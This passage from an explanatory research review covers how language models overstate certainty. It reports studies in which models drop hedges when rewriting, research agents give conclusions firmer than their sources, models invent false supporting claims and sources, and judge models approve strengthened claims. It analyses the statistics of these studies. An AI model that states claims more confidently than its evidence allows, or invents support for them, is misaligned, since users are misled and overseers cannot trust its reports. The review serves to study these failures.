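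The researchers had a judge model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two versions of each text side by side without being told which was the original. The judge chose the more confident version on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts differed only in strength, the weaker one counted. If they favored different versions, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers used direct comparison because scoring each text separately missed small changes. One older classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

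To validate the judge, 129 annotators rated pairs from a set of 240. An annotator's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the mean rating of the others, while the judge's had a correlation of 0.47. The judge is therefore at least as good as a typical person at this task. But people agreed only weakly, so the judge's ratings are more reliable in aggregate than individually.

An earlier version of the judge, which chose only between A, B and a tie, was also tested on edits with a known direction. It detected 99 of 100 edits that lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that raised it. On 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. Either some of those pairs were not equal or the judge is slightly biased towards finding increases, so small imbalances in the results below should be treated with caution.

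### Scientific findings and radiology sentences

Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They paraphrased both sets, rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table gives the certainty distortion for each task and the number of increases in certainty for every decrease.

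| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
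| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Distortion reached 75% of outputs, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In paraphrasing a finding that happiness after having a child "may be strongest" the first time, Gemini replaced "may be" with "is".

Most of the changes were slight. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, distortion in the news task falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Part of the news result also comes from asking for journalism, since journalists often drop hedges too. Human-written news versions of the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9%, but the comparison is loose because their writers had different information and aims.

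The sentences most like an initial hedge are those in the least certain quarter of each set. Four of the five models made 50–75% of these sentences more certain in science, and models did so for 25–30% in radiology. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a very uncertain sentence has more room to rise in certainty than to fall. But most models lowered the certainty of the most certain quarter less often, doing so for 20–50% of those sentences in science and under 16% in radiology.

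Some increases in certainty come from stronger wording rather than a lost hedge. Claude and Gemini strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already among the most certain. In one case, "We show" became "Our analysis proves". Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, as one would expect if models were cutting qualifiers. But even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models raised certainty in 45–55% of cases, so they must have been replacing weak words with strong ones as well as deleting hedges.

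The upward bias also varies by model. When the full GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 46.1% of them, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it in 31.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty more often than it lowered it, by 31.7% to 24.0%.

### One pass or five

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly, and compared every version with the original. In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. In one sentence, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became effusions that "may be present" and finally "are present". In science, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

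Claude lost fewer hedges in later passes. After five passes, it had made 40% of the sentences more certain. If each pass had done this to 20% of the sentences not yet affected, the total would have been 67%. Many sentences probably had no hedge to lose, because the researchers had chosen half of the radiology sentences for being certain.

The density of hedges may explain the difference between the two fields. The radiology sentences contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. A sentence with one hedge can lose it in a single restatement, while a sentence with several can become firmer over several restatements. Belem and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, because the two sets of sentences differ in many other ways.

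Models seem to lose more hedges when they also have to summarise. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models turn 1,200 clinical documents into handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Without a suitable warning in the prompt, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the hedged findings into definite assertions. An explicit instruction to preserve hedged statements did not fully prevent this. The rates are approximate because a rule-based program marked the findings, and reviewers judged only 82% of its marks correct.

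The kind of hedge may also matter. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube transcripts tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal hedges increased by a smaller amount or did not change significantly. An opening such as "I'm not certain, but" is conversational, so it could be lost more easily than a "may" inside the claim.

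### Sampling, instructions and belief

Models usually sample each token at random from the likely ones, so they could drop a hedge by chance. Belem and colleagues tested this with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. On the scientific tasks, distortion rose by 9–20%, and most of the additional changes raised certainty. The firmer wording is therefore often the most probable one for these models.

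Prompt instructions reduced the distortion somewhat. The researchers first asked the models to preserve the meaning, then added a request not to hallucinate, and finally one to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three requests, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% on scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% on news. The request to preserve certainty removed most of the upward bias. On paraphrases, increases then made up 19.4 of the 40.1 points, so the models still changed certainty often, but about equally in both directions.

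The study also tested whether models strengthen the claims they believe. It asked each model how strongly it supported or opposed every scientific claim, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The two were not meaningfully correlated (about −0.1). This is the most direct evidence that a model's wording can become firmer without the model becoming more confident, although its stated opinion is only a rough measure of its confidence.

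### Conclusions firmer than the documents behind them

A research report restates many documents at once. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support in the cited documents but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Their measure, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any hedges and limits attached.
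2. Two agents go through the full text of every cited document. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other collects evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the evidence bears on, such as cost or performance.
4. It files each piece of evidence under an aspect, so that findings on the same point stand together.
5. GPT-5 scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest repair that would make it faithful. A score of 1 means no repair, 2 an added caveat, 3 a change to its scope or confidence, 4 a recast conclusion and 5 a different one.

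One report by Gemini Deep Research claimed that if a car combines satellite positioning with other sensors, a fake satellite signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". This claim scored 4. The cited documents supported the idea that such systems often detect fake signals, but also described failures and delays.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. GPT Sol 5.6 had the lowest mean scores, 1.82–1.93 across the sets, and Gemini Deep Research had the highest, 3.05–3.27. GPT Luna 5.6 scored about as well as Sol. The table covers the largest set, ResearcherBench.

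| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Documents per report | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27.4% | 9.9 | 27.7% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 28.9% | 8.6 | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 18.8 | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 9.8 | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 17.4 | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 39.2 | unknown |

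The differences between systems may be smaller than those in GPT-5's scores. On 73 claims that people also scored, GPT-5 gave Luna a mean of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04, while a human annotator gave them 1.96 and 2.71. The annotator ranked the systems in the same order, but agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more.

If hedges are lost over the course of a report, longer reports should have firmer conclusions. Among reports by the same system, the rank correlation between length and score was only 0.12, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. But this is weak evidence against the view, because a long report doesn't necessarily restate its conclusions more often than a short one.

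A system may also score high because it never read the source's hedge. SmoothScore uses the full text of the cited documents, but most of the systems opened few of those pages and relied mainly on search results. To separate unread evidence from lost qualifiers, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again with different prompts. Some prompts included the full documents, and some included calibration instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language that the sources did not clearly support.

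| Condition | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Even with the full documents in its prompt, Sonnet 5 overstated about half of its conclusions. That fits the view that qualifiers get lost in restatement, because the prompt included them. Adding the instructions halved the share of overstated conclusions, so the model could keep many of the qualifiers when asked. However, SmoothScore penalises only overstatement, so a report that hedged everything would score well, and these results can't rule out some needless hedging.

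### Why the change is easy to miss

A model could in principle check a restatement against the original and put the hedge back. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well models do such checks by changing the strength of one claim in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judge models then decided whether each altered passage preserved the original meaning. In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence, which it copied word for word. The judges should have rejected every passage, so each approval is an error.

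| Judge | Only the edit | Reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages that received a valid verdict both with and without rewording, rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved the same change in a reworded passage, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". So a judge can identify a stronger claim and still approve it because the overall message is the same.

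A checklist covering qualifications, frequency and scope cut the judges' false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. It may also make judges too strict. With the checklist, GLM rejected eight of 77 passages that differed from the original only by an added heading.

In a review of 24 reworded passages, 20 had a possible change of meaning besides the planted one. Those extra changes should have made rejection more likely, which makes the rise in approvals more striking. A single model, Gemma 4 31B, produced all the rewrites, and Kaliutau chose the passages to make a clear test, so the rates do not apply to ordinary editing.

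### From a rewrite to a single answer

All of these experiments compare a source with an output, whereas confidence creep concerns the beginning and end of one output. The closest match is a long answer that finishes with a summary. Here is an invented one about the footbridge:

> The footbridge may have opened in 1987, though I'm not certain of the date. The council probably paid for it out of the flood repair fund.
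>
> [Three paragraphs about the flood and the design of the bridge]
>
> In summary, the council opened the footbridge in 1987 and paid for it out of the flood repair fund.

The summary repeats both claims from the first paragraph but drops all three expressions of doubt. Since it adds no information, the claims are as likely to be true as before. Any rise in expressed confidence therefore widens the overconfidence gap by the same amount, although this is harmful only if the opening was not too cautious.

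The rewriting results apply only partly to this case. The first paragraph is still in the context when the model writes the summary, so the figures for a single pass are more relevant than those for five. A summary also has to be short, and the model is not told to preserve meaning, so it could lose more hedges than a paraphrase would. In support of this, when Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase whole academic abstracts or summarise them in a sentence, certainty increased 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as it decreased, though they had not validated their judge against human ratings on this task. All these studies had models restate other people's claims, and models may treat their own hedges differently.

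Lost hedges also can't explain everything in the earlier sections. The debaters raised their bets even though they gave a new number each time and had no qualifier to drop. And gpt-oss-20b restated a guess about the fellowship and also invented sources for it.

SmoothScore would not detect the lost hedge in the footbridge answer. Its instructions for extracting claims allow only one version of each conclusion, so it would never compare the opening with the summary. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a more suitable design, in which a language model separately rated the strength of the main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of each journal article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion.

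The same comparison would work on model answers. Researchers would pick hedged and unhedged claims from the opening paragraphs and find the sentences that repeat them in the closing summaries. A judge would then compare each pair of sentences in both orders, without seeing the surrounding text or knowing which sentence came first in the answer. As a control, the model would also write a summary straight after the opening, before the rest of the answer.

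Suppose 100 claims are hedged and 100 are flat, and every summary repeats its claim. The final summaries state 45 of the hedged claims flatly and add a hedge to five of the flat ones, so the number of flat claims rises from 100 to 140. If the early summaries raise it to 135, restating the claims accounts for 35 of the 40, and the text between the early and final summaries adds the other five.

To test whether the model's confidence has also risen, the researchers would force an answer at the end of the opening and again just before the final summary. If the probability of 1987 is 60% both times, the summary has lost a hedge that was still warranted. If it has risen to 85% with no improvement in accuracy, the added confidence is unjustified, and better summarising alone would not fix the problem.

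## Whether accuracy keeps pace with confidence in long factual answers

In long factual answers, later claims are usually less likely to be true than earlier ones, so firmer wording late in an answer is usually unjustified. Even a model that keeps the same tone throughout becomes overconfident as its accuracy drops. Researchers disagree about why accuracy drops and whether the problem is worse in larger models.

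### Snowballing in 2023

One explanation is snowballing, which Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator both represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no.
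- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can you get from this city to that one? The answer was always no.

Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and often chose the wrong one. They then justified the wrong answer with a false claim, such as a factor that the prime doesn't have or a flight that isn't on the list. The researchers extracted this claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4, for example, said that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When asked separately whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered no.

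| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The paper's counts for ChatGPT on senators, 98 of 153, give 64.1%, not 68.6%.)

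Zhang and colleagues argue that these questions take more steps of computation than a model can perform before writing its first word. The first word is therefore partly a guess, and the model then writes an explanation consistent with it. Asking the models to think step by step cut the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

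The recognition rates may be somewhat inflated. The right reply to a check was usually "no", and the researchers did not run the same checks on true claims, so a model inclined to say "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes. The answers also began with a flat "yes" or "no" rather than a hedge, and the researchers did not measure confidence afterwards. The study does show that a model can write false claims to support an earlier one even when it could have identified them as false.

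Researchers have since studied the effect in conversations about images, as *PHRBench* (2026) describes, and in chains of agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o's ability to detect false claims fell by 21.1 percentage points as the claims passed through four stages.

### Running out of reliable facts

A biography is different, because its first sentence rarely forces the model to invent the rest. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies and labelled each fact right or wrong. They then looked for the point $k$ that best separated right facts from wrong ones:

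$$\text{drift score} = \max_k \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{share right before } k + \text{share wrong after } k\bigr).$$

The average score was 0.78, which they consider high because they would expect about 0.5 from a text with no clear separation. But choosing the best $k$ raises the score even for such a text. If right and wrong facts alternate in a 44-fact biography that begins with a right one, a split after the first fact gives 0.76. Their comparison of the biographies with shuffled versions of the same facts is better evidence. More than 40% of the biographies showed significant drift in that comparison.

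In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested why longer answers are less accurate. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked the facts against Wikipedia and Google. Accuracy fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the first 100 words of the long biographies were as accurate as the short ones, and facts were evenly spread, the other 400 words would be about 89.5% accurate.

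To test for snowballing, the researchers planted errors in the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. Accuracy fell by 14 points in the first sentence but by only half a point in the second, and it rose slightly across all the later sentences, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies, the correlation between errors in consecutive facts was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for facts further apart.

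A 200-word section on someone's career was about as accurate after 400 words on their early life as after 100, so a long context did not explain the drop in accuracy either. GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write more about one subject. When it wrote 400 words on early life and another 400 on career, 86.0% of the facts were right, compared with 88.3% when it divided each answer between the two subjects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models state their most reliable facts first and less reliable details later.

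These results are compatible with the 2023 experiments because few other facts in a biography depend on the date of birth, whereas the claim that a prime is not prime can only be supported with false factors. The footbridge answer falls between the two, because a wrong opening date would undermine the inference about the safety code but not a description of the flood.

### Accuracy by position in the answer

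*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the decline in 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. The models wrote long answers to prompts from three sets: biographies (FActScore), open-domain topics (LongFact++), and subjects that people had asked chatbots about (WildHallucinations). Claude extracted the claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported, using web search for the first two sets and a fixed collection of pages for the third.

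For each model and set, Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the log-odds that a claim is unsupported:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsupported})}{P(\text{supported})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{position} + u.$$

Position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and $u$ allows some answers to be less accurate than others throughout. The slope $\beta_1$ was reliably above zero in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and set, so the decline is not limited to one model family. Some of the decline may come from the labelling, because later claims tend to be more obscure and Claude may fail to find support for claims that are true but obscure. Chakrabarti did not check the labels against human judgements.

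The table gives the fitted rates for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The final rates and the rises in percentage points are calculated from the paper's starting rates and relative rises.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 13.9% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 48.5% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 86.6% |
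| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82.1% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 152.8% |

If the 32B model conveyed 90% confidence in every claim, it would be almost perfectly calibrated at the start of an answer, when 88.9% of its claims are supported, and about 18 points overconfident at the end.

### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti opens the paper by stating, "Bigger language models are less reliable." He bases this on the last column of the table, which depends heavily on the starting rate. The smallest model starts with 63.0% of its claims unsupported, so its relative rise could not exceed 59% even if every claim at the end were unsupported. The largest starts at 11.1% and could rise ninefold. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the 4B model and smaller for the two largest models.

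The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, has the same problem. It compares relative rises of 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 229.6% for Qwen3-32B on biographies. The smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so it had little room to get worse. In percentage points, the rises were about 5 and 32, so the larger model's rise was still about six times as large.

On the two sets other than LongFact++, larger models were not always more accurate by the end of an answer. On biographies, about 45% of Qwen3-32B's last claims were unsupported, compared with 36% for Qwen3-14B, though the estimates are imprecise. On WildHallucinations, the figures were 85% and 70%, and the smallest model's was 92%. But on all three sets, the smallest Qwen3 model's first claims were unsupported more often than the largest model's last ones.

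The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the opening of an answer can be a worse guide to the accuracy of the rest for a large model than for a small one. On LongFact++, judging Qwen3-32B's last claims by its first ones would overestimate their accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 for the smallest model.

### When one unsupported claim follows another

Chakrabarti also tested whether unsupported claims come in runs, by comparing how often a claim is unsupported after another unsupported claim ($U$) and after a supported one ($S$):

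$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(U_{\text{next}} \mid U)}{P(U_{\text{next}} \mid S)}.$$

To reduce the effect of subjects that a model knows nothing about, he used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. The relative risk rose from 1.08 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1.71 for Qwen3-8B. (Using all answers, it rose from 1.28 to 2.85.)

| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference in points | Relative risk |
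|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti interprets this as snowballing that gets stronger with scale. But from 1.7B parameters up, the difference in points barely changes, and the ratio grows because the rate after a supported claim falls.

Unsupported claims can also occur in runs without one causing the next. An answer's first five claims might be supported and its last five unsupported simply because the model has run out of facts it knows well. In that answer, the next claim is unsupported one time in five after a supported claim and every time after an unsupported one. The relative risk is 5, although no error has caused another. Chakrabarti's restriction to mixed answers doesn't remove this effect, because the example is a mixed answer.

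### Bias, risk and token uncertainty

The paper's explanation compares each model with a larger one, which it calls the oracle. For each token $x$ that the model might write next, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x).$$

Averaged over the model's own probabilities, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}.$$

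Suppose a model is about to write the footbridge's year as a single token and gives 1985 and 1987 a probability of 50% each. If the oracle gives each of them 25% and divides the rest among other years, $\delta$ is 0.69 for both, so the error is all bias. If the oracle gives 80% to 1985 and 20% to 1987, $\delta$ is −0.47 for the first and 0.92 for the second. The squared bias is then 0.05 and the risk is 0.48, because the error depends heavily on which year the model picks. The model's token entropy, the uncertainty in its own probabilities, is the same in both cases, so the risk can't be detected from entropy.

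Both parts of the squared error, bias and risk, shrink as models grow, but bias shrinks faster, so risk's share rises from 31% at 1.7B parameters to 49% at 14B. Both measure disagreement with a stronger model, which can itself be wrong.

All the measures jump at the first unsupported claim and then fall at different speeds. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B compared with Qwen3-14B, with risk as a standard deviation:

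| Measure | Before | At the first unsupported claim | Level it settles at | Tokens to fall halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Mean disagreement | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Risk | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

Across the four models tested, entropy fell halfway within one token, while risk took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do the same. Chakrabarti concludes that the risk remains after the model's uncertainty has passed. But the lag is only a few words, and for Qwen3-8B, entropy and risk both settle about 10% above their earlier levels. Mean disagreement stays about 30% above its earlier level, which is better evidence of a lasting effect.

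Token entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, not how confident the text sounds. Once a model has written the first half of an invented surname, the second half is easy to predict, so entropy would drop in the same way even in a sentence full of hedges. Entropy also returns to roughly where it was before the claim, so it is not evidence that the model became surer than it was at the start.

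Another measure, semantic entropy, was 28–34% lower on later unsupported claims than on the first. It sorts 25 other answers to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or are neutral, and is low when most fall into one category. If none of the other answers mentions an invented detail, all 25 are neutral and the score is zero, just as it would be if all 25 supported the claim. The later claims may therefore score lower because they are more obscure, not because the model is more confident.

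### Reducing the risk during writing

To test whether risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti changed the models' probabilities as they wrote. Whenever a model strongly underrated the oracle's preferred token, the procedure replaced its probabilities over a short window with

$$q(x) \propto p_{\text{model}}(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean disagreement. The $\lambda$ term makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far from that mean, and $\nu$ keeps the mean unchanged. The best setting for each model halved the variance. The table shows the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer.

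| Model | Answers | Unsupported, unchanged | Unsupported, reduced risk | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 22 | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86 | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

The answers stayed the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models did not improve by writing less. For the Qwen3 and OLMo models, settings meant to increase the variance produced no improvement, which suggests that the gains did not come from merely disturbing the text. Still, the samples are small, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which exaggerates the reductions. For Llama-3.2-1B, his paired comparison gives a drop of 25 points, not the 33 in the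 table.

The experiment is also weak evidence for snowballing. The oracle intervened on 16 to 48 of the roughly 255 tokens in each answer, so it kept guiding the model well after the first error. A test of snowballing would correct the first false claim and then let the model continue without help. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what such control could achieve, because the method needs a stronger model running alongside.

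A second version intervened only between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21–60% of the second ones. But it used only cases in which the second claim was unsupported, so regenerating that claim without the intervention would often have produced a supported one. In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, only half of the claims after an unsupported one were unsupported. For that model, the intervention prevented 33–39% of the second unsupported claims, no better than one would expect from another random draw.

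### Confidence by position

If accuracy falls over a long answer, a well-calibrated model should become less confident towards the end. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) checked for this by dividing the claims in long answers into five equal parts. When models judged their own claims, their confidence fell as the answer went on. When confidence was measured by how often a claim appeared in other answers to the same prompt, it was lowest in the middle, perhaps because introductions and conclusions tend to repeat general statements. The paper contrasts its self-assessment results with earlier work in which confidence based on token probabilities rose.

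The decline in self-assessed confidence is the best sign that models can track their falling accuracy. However, the paper does not report accuracy for the same five parts, so it is unclear whether confidence fell far enough to match the drop in accuracy. The judgements also came from separate prompts, not from the answers themselves.

Averaging over whole answers can hide a lot of miscalibration, because overconfidence in some claims cancels out underconfidence in others. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies, one self-assessment method had an expected calibration error of 8.3 points when measured by answer but 24.8 when measured by claim.

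### Hedging in short and long answers

In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the wording readers see in short and long answers. For each subject, such as a film or a disease, they asked separate short questions about several facts and one question that called for all of those facts in a long answer. In both cases they told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if none of the model's five attempts gave the right answer.

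| Model | Unknown facts hedged, long | Unknown facts hedged, short | Unhedged claims right, long | Unhedged claims right, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 2.8% | 75.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 2.9% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 2.4% | 58.0% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 1.9% | 70.2% | 75.2% |
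| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 3.5% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.9% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0% | 4.1% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |

Eight of the ten models hedged unknown facts less often in long answers than in short ones, though the difference for Qwen2-7B is negligible. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hedged them more often. Nine of the ten models were also less accurate in long answers when they didn't hedge. But even in short answers, no model hedged more than 5.4% of the facts it didn't know, so length only slightly worsens an existing lack of hedging.

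Long answers did have the advantage that, for nine of the ten models, a larger share of the hedges concerned facts the model didn't know. GPT-4's share was 13.8% in long answers and 4.8% in short ones. Yang and colleagues did not record where in the long answers the hedges appeared, so their results don't show whether models hedge less towards the end.

These are older models, but work from 2026 also finds that wrong claims often carry no hedge. In the short answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, the share of wrong answers with no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Removing a necessary detail from the question made errors more common but did not significantly increase hedging on wrong answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has models state what they remember separately from what a document contains. In that study, a Qwen model used no hedge word in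 67% of its answers, and a Llama model used none in 29%.

Models also hedge correct claims, which makes people trust those claims less. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, when the system hedged some of its correct turns, people's average rating of how likely those turns were to be correct fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100.

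## Whether observations correct an agent's confidence during a run

An agent that writes "may" early in a run and "was" later could be right to change its wording, because a file, a web search or a program's output may have settled the matter in between. An observation justifies more confidence in a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. How much confidence should rise depends on how much more likely it is.

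### How a tentative reading becomes a finding

Suppose a town asks an agent whether its footbridge needs testing under the 1990 safety code. The agent works in steps and carries only its notes from one step to the next. The scan of the council's minutes is blurred, and the agent can be 70% confident that the bridge's opening year reads 1987 rather than 1997.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it writes | Justified confidence in 1987 |
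|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The blurred scan | Reasoning: "Probably 1987, could be 1997." Notes: "Minutes: bridge opened 1987." | 70% |
| 2 | The safety code | Notes: "Code covers bridges opened in 1990 or later." | 70% |
| 3 | Its notes | Notes: "Bridge exempt from testing." | 70% |
| 4 | The builder's undated drawings | Notes: "Steel, two spans, 40 metres." | 70% |
| 5 | Its notes | Final report: "The bridge opened in 1987 and is exempt from the code." | 70% |

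The doubt disappears at the first handoff, when the agent copies the date and its source into the notes but leaves out "could be 1997". In every later step, the agent accurately reports the information it received. It records the code correctly in step 2, draws a valid conclusion from two notes in step 3, and repeats what the notes contain in step 5. Someone who checks the report against the notes will find no discrepancy and would have to reopen the scan to see the problem. If the agent produces 100 reports like this one, each conveying 95% confidence, about 30 of the dates will be wrong, so the reports are overconfident by 25 percentage points.

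In the rewriting experiments, models dropped hedges that were still in their input, whereas here the final step has no hedge to preserve. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares versions of an agent that gives a confidence score at every step and explains any concerns or possible missing information. The versions differ only in whether the score and explanation are discarded before the next step or kept in the agent's history. The test used simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a detail the agent needed to ask about.

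Matsnev's method, which also scores doubt about the request separately, had an F1 score 73% higher than the version that discards doubt and 36% higher than the version that keeps it. F1 is high when an agent asks the necessary questions and few others. Dividing 1.73 by 1.36 suggests that keeping the doubt raised F1 by about 27%, though this is a rough estimate from averages over five models. It also concerns whether agents ask for help, not how sure their final reports sound.

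### Which observations should reduce doubt

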